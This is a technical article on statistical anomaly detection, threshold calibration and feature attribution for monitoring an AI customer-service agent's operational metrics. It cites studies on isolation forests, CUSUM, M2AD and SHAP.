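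$$s=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $H(k)\approx\ln k+0.5772$. The constant $c(n)$ is the average path length that one would expect in a random tree of that size. For 256 windows it is about 10.25, so a window with an average path of 10.25 scores 0.5, and a window with an average path of 4 scores $2^{-4/10.25}\approx0.76$. Because trees with 256 windows stop at a depth of 8, implementations usually add the expected number of further cuts for windows that are still together at that point.

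The isolation forest method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, can handle several clusters and runs quickly. It also depends less on a clean history, because if 1% of past windows contain failures, a sample of 256 windows includes only two or three of those. In *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, Pelletier (2024) proves that the method is effective at finding geometrically isolated points, but adds that its statistical properties are otherwise poorly understood.

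Each cut uses only one feature, which is an important weakness. The hour with +2 steps and −2 hand-overs is not extreme in either feature, so random cuts may take almost as long to isolate it as an ordinary hour. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes this limitation and notes that extensions with slanted cuts are still limited to straight cuts, though these would be enough here. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) describes cuts in arbitrary directions, which can use the difference between two features. For the shop's hour that difference is 4, about four and a half times its usual standard deviation, so a suitable slanted cut could isolate the hour quickly.

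An isolation forest is also a poor measure of severity when it scores new windows. All cuts lie within the range of the past data, so an hour with steps at +60 gets the same score as one with steps at +6 if both exceed every past value and agree on the other features. Irrelevant features lengthen the path too. If an hour stands out in one feature out of six, only about one cut in six uses that feature.

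### A boundary around normal windows

*Support vector data description* (SVDD) fits the smallest sphere that contains nearly all healthy windows. It chooses a centre $a$ and a radius $r$ to solve

$$\min_{a,r,\xi}\; r^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\quad\text{with}\quad \|\phi(x_i)-a\|^2\le r^2+\xi_i,\;\;\xi_i\ge 0.$$

Here $\phi$ transforms the features, and $\xi_i$ measures how far the past window $x_i$ lies outside the sphere. The constant $C$ sets the penalty for leaving windows outside. With $C=1/(\nu n)$, at most a share $\nu$ of the past windows can lie outside, so $\nu=0.01$ allows at most ten out of 1,000. The score of a new window $x$ is $\|\phi(x)-a\|^2-r^2$, which is positive when the window lies outside the sphere.

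Without a transformation, a sphere centred on the medians treats both hours with deviations of 2 alike, since each lies 2.83 spreads from the centre. A transformation based on local similarity lets the boundary bend to follow correlated features or enclose weekdays and weekends separately. The operator must then choose the distance at which two windows count as similar. If this distance is too small, the boundary wraps tightly around individual past windows and the detector flags most new ones. If it is too large, the boundary is again almost a sphere. The right distance is hard to identify without labelled failures. The boundary also depends mainly on the few past windows at its edge, so a handful of unusual or faulty ones can change it considerably.

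### Small deviations that add up

All of these scores judge one window at a time, although a forecast uses earlier windows to do so. If a model update raises the agent's average from 4.0 to about 4.4 steps, the typical deviation is only +1.5, and most hours look normal. Pooling ten hours would make the change visible, but the operator would have to choose the length in advance. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) collects the evidence without a fixed length. For the standardised deviation $z_t$ in window $t$, it is

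$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-\kappa),\qquad S_0=0.$$

The detector keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero. Each window adds its deviation minus an allowance $\kappa$. In healthy operation, deviations average zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back down. With $\kappa=0.5$, a steady average deviation of 1.5 adds a net 1 per window. Starting from zero, an alarm that sounds when the sum exceeds 5 would sound at about the sixth window.

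A rule that flags deviations above 3 would be much slower. When deviations average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, a single window exceeds 3 only about 7% of the time, so the rule takes 15 windows on average to raise an alarm. The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms. With these settings it averages about 930 healthy windows between them, compared with about 740 for the rule. It reacts to a large fault at once, as when the suspect hour's deviation of +6 lifts the sum from 0 to 5.5 in one window. A second sum with the sign of $z_t$ reversed catches lasting falls, such as a drop in ratings.

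The best value of $\kappa$ is half the shift that the operator wants to catch, according to *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026). This choice gives the shortest average delay for that shift among all charts with the same average time between false alarms. A $\kappa$ of 0.5 is therefore best for a shift of 1, and 0.75 would be best for the shift of 1.5. SigmaXL defaults to a $\kappa$ of 0.5 and an alarm limit of 5, but also mentions a recommendation to use a larger $\kappa$, such as 0.9, to avoid false alarms and ignore shifts too small to matter.

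These figures hold only if windows are independent and the baseline is exact. If the true median of healthy hours has moved by 0.6 spreads, the sum gains 0.1 per window on average and eventually passes the limit with no fault present. A sales campaign that affects ten hours in a row can cause the same false alarm sooner. A CUSUM also misses brief faults that recur at long intervals, because the sum falls back between them.

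### Where to set the threshold

An operator can choose a threshold based on how many false alarms people can handle. If each window covers an hour, a month has about 720 windows, so one false alarm a month is a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of about 0.14%. The operator then scores a set of healthy windows and sets the threshold at the score that only a share $\alpha$ of them exceeds. The detector's baseline should not include these windows, because a detector tends to score the windows in its baseline as more normal than new ones.

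When $\alpha$ is small, this threshold depends on only a few scores. With 1,000 healthy windows and a target of 0.1%, it depends on the highest one or two. If the operator uses the highest score as the threshold, the expected false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,001. But there is a 5% chance that the true rate is at least 0.3%, three times the target, even if the windows are independent and future healthy operation is just like the past.

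*Peaks over threshold* is a method that uses more of the data. It fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to all scores above a moderately high value $u$ and extrapolates from there. If $N_u$ of $N$ healthy scores exceed $u$, the threshold for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is

$$\text{threshold}=u+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha N}{N_u}\right)^{-\gamma}-1\right],$$

where $\beta$ describes the scale of the tail and $\gamma$ how slowly it thins out.

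In the example with two features, suppose that 50 of 1,000 healthy hours have a squared distance above 6. If the deviations are exactly normal, $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ approaches 0, and the formula gives the textbook cut-off of 13.8 for a rate of 0.1%. If $\gamma$ is instead 0.3, because extreme hours are more common than a normal distribution implies, the cut-off becomes 20.9. The hour with more steps and fewer hand-overs has a squared distance of 20, so it would count as abnormal under the textbook cut-off but normal under the higher one.

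Fitting the tail doesn't guarantee the chosen rate either. Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, applied this method to data from 28 servers at a large internet company, with 38 measurements per minute over about five weeks. They trained the detectors on the first half of the data and set the tail probability to 1 in 10,000, which would allow two or three minutes per server to be falsely flagged in the second half. OmniAnomaly, a deep neural network, instead raised an average of 147 separate alarms per server, about 100 of them outside any real anomaly. One server produced more than a third of all the alarms, so the average overstates the problem for most servers, but few came close to the intended rate.

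Failures among the supposedly healthy windows make a detector less sensitive. In the earlier example of 1,008 hours, eight contained a failure. A target rate of 0.5% allows five windows above the threshold. If all eight failures are counted as healthy and have the highest scores, those five windows would all be failures. The threshold would then fall among the scores of past failures, so the detector would miss new failures of ordinary severity.

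Contamination also distorts the baseline. Suppose that in 5% of the shop's past hours an unnoticed fault put steps at +4 and hand-overs at −4. If the software calculates means and correlations from all hours, the correlation falls from 0.6 to about −0.1, and both spreads grow by about 30%. The squared distance of the hour at (+2, −2) then falls from 20 to about 3.4, so the detector would classify it as normal. Medians and MADs protect the scale of each feature, but correlations need a separate robust estimate. No robust method helps if the fault was present in most of the history, as it could have been with Wu's failed backups.

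### One calibrated score from many features

*M2AD* combines several of these steps into one detector for machines with many sensors. Alnegheimish, He and colleagues (2025) built it for equipment in Amazon's warehouses, where separate thresholds on each sensor were sending technicians many false alarms.

The detector first uses a neural network to forecast each sensor's next value from all sensors' recent values and background information such as how busy the machine is. It then calculates each sensor's forecast error, either at single points or averaged over neighbouring points. Averaging can reveal a modest error that persists, but works less well for short spikes. On two of three public datasets, using single-point errors gave roughly twice the F1 score of using averaged errors, where F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$.

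The errors of different sensors are not directly comparable, so M2AD converts each into a *p-value*, the probability that a healthy machine would produce an error at least as extreme. To do this, it fits a mixture of normal distributions to each sensor's errors in training. A mixture can represent a motor that is either running or shut down, which a single normal distribution can't. M2AD then combines the p-values $p_k$ of all $d$ sensors with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

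$$S=-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\lambda_k\ln p_k.$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ prevent a system with many sensors from drowning out one with few. If all weights are 1 and the sensors are independent, $S$ follows a known distribution for healthy machines, the chi-square distribution with $2d$ degrees of freedom. Sensors on the same machine are rarely independent, though, so M2AD fits a gamma distribution to the values of $S$ in the training data. Its shape $\alpha$ and scale $\theta$ come from their mean and variance:

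$$\alpha=\frac{(\text{mean of }S)^2}{\text{variance of }S},\qquad \theta=\frac{\text{variance of }S}{\text{mean of }S}.$$

(This $\alpha$ is a shape and not a false-alarm rate.) The threshold is the value that the fitted distribution exceeds with the chosen probability.

For six independent features, $S$ has a mean of 12, a variance of 24 and a 99.9% cut-off of 32.9. If the features move together and the variance doubles to 48, the gamma distribution has $\alpha=3$ and $\theta=4$, and the 99.9% cut-off rises to 44.9. Keeping the cut-off at 32.9 would then cause false alarms in about 1.2% of healthy windows instead of 0.1%. At a fixed cut-off, a larger $\theta$ means a longer tail and so more false alarms, although one proposition in the M2AD paper gives the opposite direction.

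On the server data that Alves and colleagues also used, calibration mattered far more than the other refinements. The full method reached an F1 of 0.913. Replacing the mixtures with single normal distributions lowered it only to 0.905, but replacing the gamma distribution with the chi-square distribution lowered it to 0.258. The published scores imply that the chi-square version had a precision of roughly 0.75 but a recall of only about 0.16, which means its cut-off was too high for these data. The chi-square cut-off was too low in the six-feature example, so calibration on real scores corrects errors in both directions.

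Fisher's sum doesn't account for how unusual a combination of deviations is. In the shop's example, a deviation of 2 in either direction has a p-value of about 0.046, so the hours at (+2, +2) and (+2, −2) both get $S\approx12.4$. The calibration adjusts the threshold for correlated features, but it doesn't change these scores. To score unusual combinations higher, M2AD relies on its forecast, which can reflect how sensors usually move together.

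Amazon's trial of M2AD covered ten months of hourly data from 130 machines at two sites. No one had labelled the real faults, so the researchers counted an alarm as correct if a repair order followed within one to seven days. By that measure, 35% of M2AD's alarms were correct at one site and 27% at the other. For the existing thresholds, which covered only vibration sensors, 19% and 23% of alarms were correct. M2AD raised about one alarm per machine every two months. On machines with workload and availability data, adding that data to M2AD cut false alarms by 16.5% and 12% at the two sites.

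Most alarms were still false by this measure, and M2AD gave advance warning of only 17% of repair orders at one site and 45% at the other. Repair orders are an imperfect record of faults. M2AD assumes that its training data contain no anomalies, and it needs retraining if normal operation changes completely.

### Simple or deep detectors?

Deep neural networks can learn more complicated patterns than a median or a correlation matrix, but several recent comparisons found little benefit from this. Alves and colleagues tested OmniAnomaly against PCA and against the plain average of all 38 standardised measurements. They tried two thresholds, one fitted to the tail of the training scores and one chosen afterwards to give the highest F1 on the test data, which a live system could not do. They counted detections both with *point adjustment*, which treats every minute of an anomaly as detected if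 the detector flags any of them, and with a stricter method that judges each minute separately. The table gives the average F1 across servers.

| Detector | Adjusted, best threshold | Adjusted, training threshold | By minute, best threshold | By minute, training threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAnomaly | 0.933 | 0.746 | 0.312 | 0.188 |
| PCA | 0.930 | 0.594 | 0.485 | 0.245 |
| Plain average | 0.886 | 0.567 | 0.414 | 0.217 |

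With point adjustment and the best threshold, PCA and OmniAnomaly, the deep network, perform practically equally. With point adjustment and the more realistic training threshold, OmniAnomaly does better because PCA raises more false alarms. PCA leads in both strict counts. The threshold and the counting method change the results more than the choice of detector does. With the training threshold, OmniAnomaly flagged on average only about a fifth of each anomaly's length, which point adjustment conceals. This may not matter to an operator who needs only one alarm per episode, but the adjusted scores still exaggerate how well the detector separates healthy minutes from faulty ones.

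Yugay and colleagues compared their linear forecast with 21 other detectors on single series. The linear forecast had the best average rank, including on a measure that requires detection within five time steps of an anomaly's start, but the ranking depended on the kind of anomaly. On the five-step measure, the linear forecast scored 0.918 for values that were unusual in their context, slightly ahead of the neural network KAN-AD at 0.909. KAN-AD did better on anomalies in the shape of a curve, scoring 0.771 against 0.479, and on anomalies in trends. The researchers suggest that deep models help when the evidence is spread over a longer stretch and no single value looks wrong.

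Other results are more favourable to deep models. In *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026), two large pretrained models adapted to anomaly detection ranked above a simple measure of variance over a moving window, although that measure ranked above several sophisticated deep detectors. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) found that if software handles their windows well, deep detectors can do better on a common benchmark than earlier comparisons suggested. But they are slower. In that study, PCA had a median running time of under one second, and the deep model TimesNet took about 100 times as long.

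The benchmarks may favour simple methods. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) obtained high scores using the absolute value of the raw data as the anomaly score. If such a simple method works, the anomalies are too obvious for the test to show what a better model would add. Alves and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the success of the plain average. The benchmark data also come from servers, spacecraft and industrial equipment, and silent failures of an AI system may be harder to spot than a server fault.

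For a system like the shop's, the small amount of data is a more practical reason to begin with simple detectors. Six weeks of hourly windows give about 1,000 rows, which is enough to estimate six medians and 15 correlations but very little to train a neural network. A robust limit on each feature, a Mahalanobis distance and a CUSUM would together catch the suspect hour, the odd combination of steps and hand-overs, and the lasting rise to 4.4 steps. Each detector can raise false alarms, so the operator has to divide the tolerable number of false alarms among them.

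## Which features explain a flagged episode?

An operator can't tell from an anomaly score alone whether to look at the agent's tools, its model or its customers. Attribution narrows the search by dividing the score among the features. Several methods do this, and they can divide the same hour's score differently.

### Each feature's own deviation

The simplest method ranks the features by how many spreads each lies from its own median. In the shop's suspect hour, steps per task come first at +6, followed by hand-overs at +3 and positive ratings at −2. An operator can check this ranking by hand. Detectors such as M2AD add up one term per feature to get their score, so they produce a similar ranking without extra computation.

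The ranking leaves out how features move together. In the hour with longer work and fewer hand-overs, the deviations were +2 and −2. Neither looks remarkable on its own, so the ranking doesn't explain why the Mahalanobis distance was so high. The ranking also describes only the data, not the detector, and a different kind of detector may have flagged the hour for another reason.

### Splitting the Mahalanobis distance

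The squared Mahalanobis distance is already a sum over features:

$$D^2=\sum_j z_j\,(R^{-1}z)_j.$$

Each term can serve as one feature's share. For two features with correlation $\rho$, the first feature's share is

$$c_1=\frac{z_1(z_1-\rho z_2)}{1-\rho^2},$$

and exchanging the two deviations gives the second. With steps at +6, hand-overs at +3 and a correlation of 0.6, steps get $6\times(6-1.8)/0.64\approx39.4$ and hand-overs get $3\times(3-3.6)/0.64\approx-2.8$. Together they make up the score of 36.6.

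Hand-overs have a negative share even though they were three spreads above their median. In healthy operation, hand-overs tend to rise with steps, so with steps at +6 the expected level was about $0.6\times6=3.6$ spreads, or 11.6% of requests, but the actual figure was 11%. If hand-overs had stayed at their median, the hour would have scored 56.3, so their rise lowered the score. The rise still affected customers, since about 38 more than usual had to wait for a person.

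### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In attribution, the features are the players and the anomaly score is the payoff. Software adds the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the score, and averages these changes over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the score for a subset $S$ of the $p$ features, feature $j$ receives

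$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\,\text{without}\,j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

*Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) explains that Shapley values are the only way to divide a score among features that meets three conditions. First, the shares add up to the full score. Second, two features that add the same amount to every subset of features get equal shares. Third, a feature's share never shrinks if its contribution to every subset stays the same or grows, a condition called monotonicity.

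The shares are unique only once we choose how to score a subset of features, which means choosing how to treat the missing ones. One option is to compute the Mahalanobis distance from the subset alone. Steps alone then score 36, hand-overs alone 9, and both together 36.6. If steps are added first, they get 36 and hand-overs get 0.6, while if hand-overs are added first, they get 9 and steps get 27.6. Averaging over the two orders gives steps a share of 31.8 and hand-overs 4.8.

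Another option is to keep every feature in the formula and set the missing ones to their normal values. Steps alone then score 56.3, because so many steps with an ordinary hand-over share would be an unusual combination. Hand-overs alone score 14.1. Averaging over both orders gives 39.4 and −2.8, exactly the direct split. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove that this holds for any number of features. The two ways of scoring a subset give the same distances only if the features in the subset are uncorrelated with the missing ones, although Mayrhofer and Filzmoser state that the distances are the same without giving this condition. In the example, steps alone score 36 by the earlier method and 56.3 by this one.

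The table extends the example to all six of the shop's features, assuming the other four are uncorrelated with each other and with these two.

| Feature | Deviation | Squared deviation | Direct split | Shapley, subsets scored alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per task | +6 | 36 | 39.4 | 31.8 |
| Hand-over to humans | +3 | 9 | −2.8 | 4.8 |
| Positive ratings | −2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tool-error share | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
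| Output length | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Requests | +0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 50.3 | 41.9 | 41.9 |

All three methods rank steps first, but they differ on second place. The direct split ranks positive ratings second, although only about 15 customers an hour leave one. Every column uses the same data, so the attribution depends on the method as well as on the hour. The direct split suits an operator who wants to know which deviations the usual correlations don't explain. Scoring subsets alone is better for a report on everything that was unusually high or low.

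For the hour at +2 and −2, both methods give each feature 10 of the 20 points. This equal split is fair, but it doesn't show that the combination was the problem, so Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also calculate interaction values for pairs of features. With one feature at its normal value, the other's deviation scores 6.25. The two deviations therefore account for 12.5 points separately, and the remaining 7.5 arise only because they occur together.

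Computing Shapley values directly takes too long when there are many features. Six features have 64 subsets, but the 60 features the shop would have after splitting by task have more than $10^{18}$. The direct split avoids this because it needs only one matrix calculation. For detectors in general, the usual tool is *SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that either estimate the values from a sample of subsets or use the model's structure. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeExplainer, which calculates exact SHAP values much faster for models built from decision trees.

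### Faster methods for isolation forests

An isolation forest's decision to flag a window can be explained by the features its trees cut on to separate that window from the others. DIFFI (Depth-based Isolation Forest Feature Importance), by Carletti and colleagues, ranks features this way across a whole forest. A feature ranks highly if cuts on it isolate anomalies early and through uneven splits, but do little to isolate normal windows.

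A simpler version, Local-DIFFI, explains a single flagged window $x$. If the window's path through tree $t$ has $h_t(x)$ cuts and the depth limit is $h_{\max}$, the feature behind each cut on that path receives

$$\frac{1}{h_t(x)}-\frac{1}{h_{\max}}.$$

The software adds up these credits over all trees and divides each feature's total by the number of cuts that used that feature. Without this division, a feature that the forest happened to use in more cuts would get too much credit. With samples of 256 windows, the depth limit is 8, so each cut on a path of two cuts gets a credit of 0.375, and each cut on a path of eight gets none.

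Carletti and colleagues compared Local-DIFFI with SHAP on artificial data in which only two of six features mattered. For every anomaly that the forest caught, both methods ranked the right feature or features first. Local-DIFFI took 0.023 seconds per case and SHAP 0.221. They also compared the methods on chemical measurements of glass, where they expected barium and aluminium to distinguish headlamp glass from window glass. Local-DIFFI usually ranked these two highest, while SHAP put barium first but magnesium second. The glass result is weaker evidence than the artificial test, because an attribution should describe what the detector did, and the forest may have relied on magnesium even if an expert would not.

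Local-DIFFI gives the same credit to every cut on a path, however little a cut achieved. Kartha, Gautrais and Vercruyssen (2021), in *Why Are You Weird?*, instead credit each cut with

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{windows before the cut}}{\text{windows left with } x}\right)-1.$$

Suppose the first cut, on output length, reduces 256 windows to 128, and the second, on steps, leaves only one. Local-DIFFI gives both features a score of 0.375 on this path. The newer method gives output length a score of 0, because halving the sample is no better than an average cut, and gives steps a score of 6. Local-DIFFI can still rank steps first after 100 trees, but only if the other trees correct the error, which they can do because cuts on steps tend to lie on short paths.

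Kartha and colleagues tested the methods by taking normal records from six public datasets and raising chosen features to three times their highest value. The explanation should then change only for those features. Their method was about as accurate as SHAP and at least as accurate as Local-DIFFI on every dataset, but most silent failures would be harder to explain than changes this large. It took about 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per case, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for SHAP. That difference matters to a payment service that must explain thousands of cases a day, but little to a shop that flags a few hours a month.

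These methods credit one feature per cut, but the shop's hour at +2 and −2 requires slanted cuts that use two features. The later method ExIFFI divides the credit for a slanted cut among the features that determine its direction. *Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* (2025) extends the approach to cuts of other shapes.

### Do attributions name the right feature?

*Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues, 2020) compares TreeExplainer with TreeInterpreter, a faster program that adds features only in the order they appear on a tree's path. Lundberg and colleagues had criticised this shortcut because it gives too little credit to cuts near the top of a tree. It can also reduce a feature's share of the credit when the model comes to depend on that feature more.

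Sharma and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict how long database queries take. They then compared pairs of queries that differed in only one of three system settings, such as the available memory. For each pair, they subtracted one query's attributions (how much each feature contributed to the prediction) from the other's and checked whether the setting that differed ranked first. It did in 76% of cases with TreeInterpreter and in 64% with TreeExplainer. When the researchers altered the settings in the data, the figures were 82% and 61%. TreeInterpreter took 0.058 seconds per case, compared with 3.44 seconds for TreeExplainer.

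TreeExplainer's mathematical guarantees did not make it more accurate in this test, partly because it tended to rank the type of database index first even when a different setting had changed. The test covered one dataset and a model that predicts running times, so it doesn't show which method is better for isolation forests. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, whose own diagnosis system used TreeInterpreter.

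Accuracy can be much lower when many measurements influence one another over time. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed in which researchers staged attacks on known sensors and controls. One variant of the paper's method ranked all the manipulated variables in its top three for 13 of 36 attacks, only some of them for nine, and none for the other 14.

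*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested whether the features ExIFFI ranks highest are the ones that most affect an isolation forest's scores. The forest scored card payments using 376 features. Replacing a payment's top-ranked feature with its normal value changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random feature. But replacing the top five changed the score by only about 3.5% on average, and those five held less than a fifth of the total attribution. A change of a few per cent can matter because isolation-forest scores vary within a narrow range, but a short list of features still left out most of what produced the score.

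The match between the feature rankings and the forest's scores also weakened over time. Across four later periods, the effect of replacing the top five features fell by 9.1%, although the forest had not changed. When Ozechi used the old forest's rankings to choose which features to replace for updated forests, the scores changed only 72% to 77% as much as they did with the updated forests' own rankings. An operator who updates the detector should therefore recalculate its explanations.

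### What an operator needs to see

An operator needs to know which features are unusual, whether each is too high or too low, by how much in ordinary units, and when the change began. A few of the underlying records are just as important. For the suspect hour, a useful alert might read: "Since 2 p.m., tasks have taken 5.5 steps on average instead of 4.0. Hand-overs to humans have risen from 8% to 11%, or about 38 extra customers an hour. Request volume and answer length are normal. Five of the longest tasks and five random ones are attached."

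The direction of a feature's change helps because a rise and a fall suggest different faults. Random records are useful because the longest tasks alone can't show whether the problem affects everyone. *NLLog* (2026), a detector for security logs, lists up to 15 log messages that influenced an alert. Each has an arrow pointing up if the message made the case look abnormal or down if it made the case look normal, and a number giving the size of its contribution.

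The time of the alarm is often a poor guide to when a fault began. With a CUSUM, the last window in which the running sum was zero gives a better estimate. In the earlier example of a lasting rise to 4.4 steps, the alarm sounded at about the sixth window, so an engineer should look for changes made about six hours earlier. For an episode of several hours, software can add up each feature's shares across the windows, but it should also record the order in which the features changed. If steps rose two hours before hand-overs did, the fault probably lies closer to the agent's work than to the support staff. *ShaTS* (2025), a version of Shapley values for time series, can divide a score among moments in time as well as among sensors.

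In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts skipped the detailed breakdowns and went straight to the recommendation. They preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar", and a reviewer who didn't know SHAP found the section about SHAP values unclear. The researchers removed the raw values and put a one-sentence summary first. The shares of 39.4 and −2.8 also belong in a technical appendix, because an operator could easily misread the negative share as a fall in hand-overs.

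*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) shows how an explanation could help a reviewer dismiss a false alarm. The paper applies an isolation forest with SHAP to artificial logs of staff opening patient records. In one suspicious case, a nurse opened a record at 2:15 a.m., 18 days after the patient's discharge, at a provider other than the patient's usual one. All three facts raised the anomaly score. In a false alarm, an on-call doctor opened a record at 8 p.m. at the patient's usual provider. The time since discharge and the session length raised the score, but the provider and the hour lowered it.

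These cases are illustrations, not evidence that the system works. Hoang planted the anomalies using rules about providers and hours, so the large SHAP values for those features are unsurprising. On the larger dataset the forest missed about 91% of the anomalies, and an explanation can't help with a case that is never flagged. The paper is also inconsistent. The abstract gives a simple set of rules a recall of 1.00 on the smaller dataset, but the results section gives 0.00. The paper puts the average size of the SHAP values for the provider feature at about 0.6 in one place, but describes the values as clustering around −4 and +4 in another.

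### An abnormal feature is not a cause

Suppose the longest tasks in the suspect hour all repeat the same order search several times. Each search returns an empty list with a normal status because the agent's copy of the order database stopped updating overnight. The agent eventually hands the customer over. Steps and hand-overs rise, while the tool-error share barely changes. Attribution can't identify the outdated database copy as the cause because the shop doesn't record the copy's age. If an engineer limited the agent to four steps, the step count would return to normal, but customers would still not find their orders.

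Faults often show up in a different part of the system from where they began. In the TIPS incident, a network provider's fault appeared as longer waiting times for the banks' replies. An attribution would have pointed to the waiting time, a good place to start investigating but not the fault itself.

Correlated features also share credit, so the number of similar features affects the ranking. Suppose the shop adds tool calls per task, which has a correlation of 0.95 with steps and also stands at +6. Steps alone would get 36 points. With both features, the total is only about 36.9, so each gets about 18.5. Another feature with 20 points would now rank first, although nothing about the agent has changed. Adding up the points of closely related features, such as those that measure effort per task, avoids this.

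An abnormal value can also come from the measurement itself, as with the capped durations at Praxa. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates measurement errors from real changes in a system because they call for different responses. Engineers who mistake a real change for a bad reading may "correct" the data and hide the fault. If they mistake a bad reading for a real change, they investigate a system that works. In the paper's tests on artificial data, SHAP was surprisingly good at locating the source of an anomaly, even without information about which variables influence which. Attribution can therefore be a good guide to where to look, though it can't establish the cause.

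Establishing a cause requires changing the suspected part and seeing whether the symptom disappears. The shop could replay the same requests with a fresh copy of the order database. If the average falls from 5.5 steps back to about 4.0, and returns to 5.5 in a replay with the old copy, the old copy explains the episode.

### Attributing a model's errors

In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues divided a model's prediction error, rather than an anomaly score, among its input features. The model used 2,185 features to predict how long hospital procedures would take, and the dataset covered 147,000 procedures. They trained the model on the first year of data and treated the next three years as a simulated deployment. They used TreeExplainer to calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the squared error, and plotted these values over time.

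In one test, researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the plot for room 6 clearly showed when it began. The method also revealed two real problems. A temporary configuration fault in the medical records caused a spike in the error from the general-anaesthesia feature. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, at first improved predictions but later worsened them, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took.

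This shows that an input is making predictions worse, which is more direct evidence of failure than an anomaly score showing that the input looks unusual. But it requires the true outcomes. A hospital knows by the end of the day how long a procedure took, while the shop has no correct answer to compare with most of its agent's replies. The demonstration was also retrospective, so it doesn't show how quickly staff would have noticed and repaired the faults in live use.

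### Do explanations help people find faults?

The most relevant experiment comes from computer security. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked 13 people who were not security analysts to identify the type of attack behind network alerts. Each participant worked both with and without an assistant, which suggested what information to examine and showed SHAP evidence for and against each type. The assistant improved their accuracy by 21.1% and reduced the time per alert by 24%. A version in which the participant and the assistant exchanged suggestions over several rounds gave mixed results.

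The experiment didn't test SHAP separately, so the improvement may have come mainly from the suggestions about where to look. It also involved only thirteen beginners, and experienced analysts may already know what to examine.

Other studies measure what users think of explanations, which is weaker evidence. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) describes a chatbot that explains unusual log entries. Ten of 13 users found it easy to use, seven said they somewhat trusted its predictions, and two said they trusted them fully. These answers don't show whether users found more faults with its help.

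An explanation can seem helpful and still lead people to the wrong conclusion. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested for this by showing 32 people product images with a detector's verdict and an explanation. An explanation counted as effective only if the participant found it helpful and judged the verdict correctly, and as misleading if the participant found it helpful but judged the verdict wrongly. One of the systems scored slightly higher on helpfulness but was considerably more likely to mislead.

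The shop could run a similar test by planting known faults in replayed traffic. Some operators would get the attribution and others only the anomaly score. The shop would record how long each operator took to find the fault and how often they blamed the wrong part. The test should include false alarms, because an explanation that makes every alert look convincing would waste the operators' time.

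## How are uninformative and misleading signals kept from raising alerts?

Even a well-explained alert wastes an operator's time if nothing is wrong, and an unfiltered detector produces many such alerts. If a team monitors 200 features in hourly windows, and each feature crosses its limit in 0.1% of healthy windows, the detector raises $200\times24\times0.001=4.8$ false alerts a day on average.

Combining the features into one score avoids this multiplication, but precision stays low when failures are rare. If two of a month's 720 windows contain a failure, a detector that catches 90% of failures and falsely flags 1% of healthy windows raises on average 1.8 correct alarms and 7.2 false ones, so only about one in five alarms is real. Catching every failure would raise precision only to 22%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.25% would raise it to 50%, so operators put a lot of work into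 filters.

Software can filter signals before scoring, by dropping features or giving them less weight, or after scoring, by suppressing anomalies or merging several into one alert. Suppressed anomalies can stay in a log for later review, but the scores contain no information from dropped features. Feedzai, which builds fraud-detection models, filters its features, and LinkedIn has measured the effect of its filter settings.

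### Features that carry little information

A sudden change in a normally constant feature is one of the clearest signs of a fault, so it is risky to filter out constant features even though they add nothing to the description of a healthy window. Such a filter would remove the share of English answers that contain Thai characters, the feature best suited to detecting one of the Claude bugs. It is safer to keep such a feature and give it a count-based rule, such as an alert after three cases in an hour.

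Near-duplicate signals can cause false alerts when hours are scored by Mahalanobis distance. Suppose steps per task and tool calls per task have a correlation of $\rho$. An hour with one signal 0.5 standard deviations above its mean and the other 0.5 below has a squared distance of $1/(2(1-\rho))$, which is 10 for a correlation of 0.95 and 50 for 0.99. If the true correlation is 0.95 but was estimated as 0.99 from a quiet training period, this ordinary hour scores 50 instead of 10 and exceeds the cut-off of 13.8.

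Dropping one of the two features solves this, but it hides any failure that makes them diverge. In Wu's 13-hour incident, incoming messages and non-empty replies would have been near-duplicates on every healthy day, and the failure was a gap between them. It is safer to keep one feature and add the difference between the two, with its own limit.

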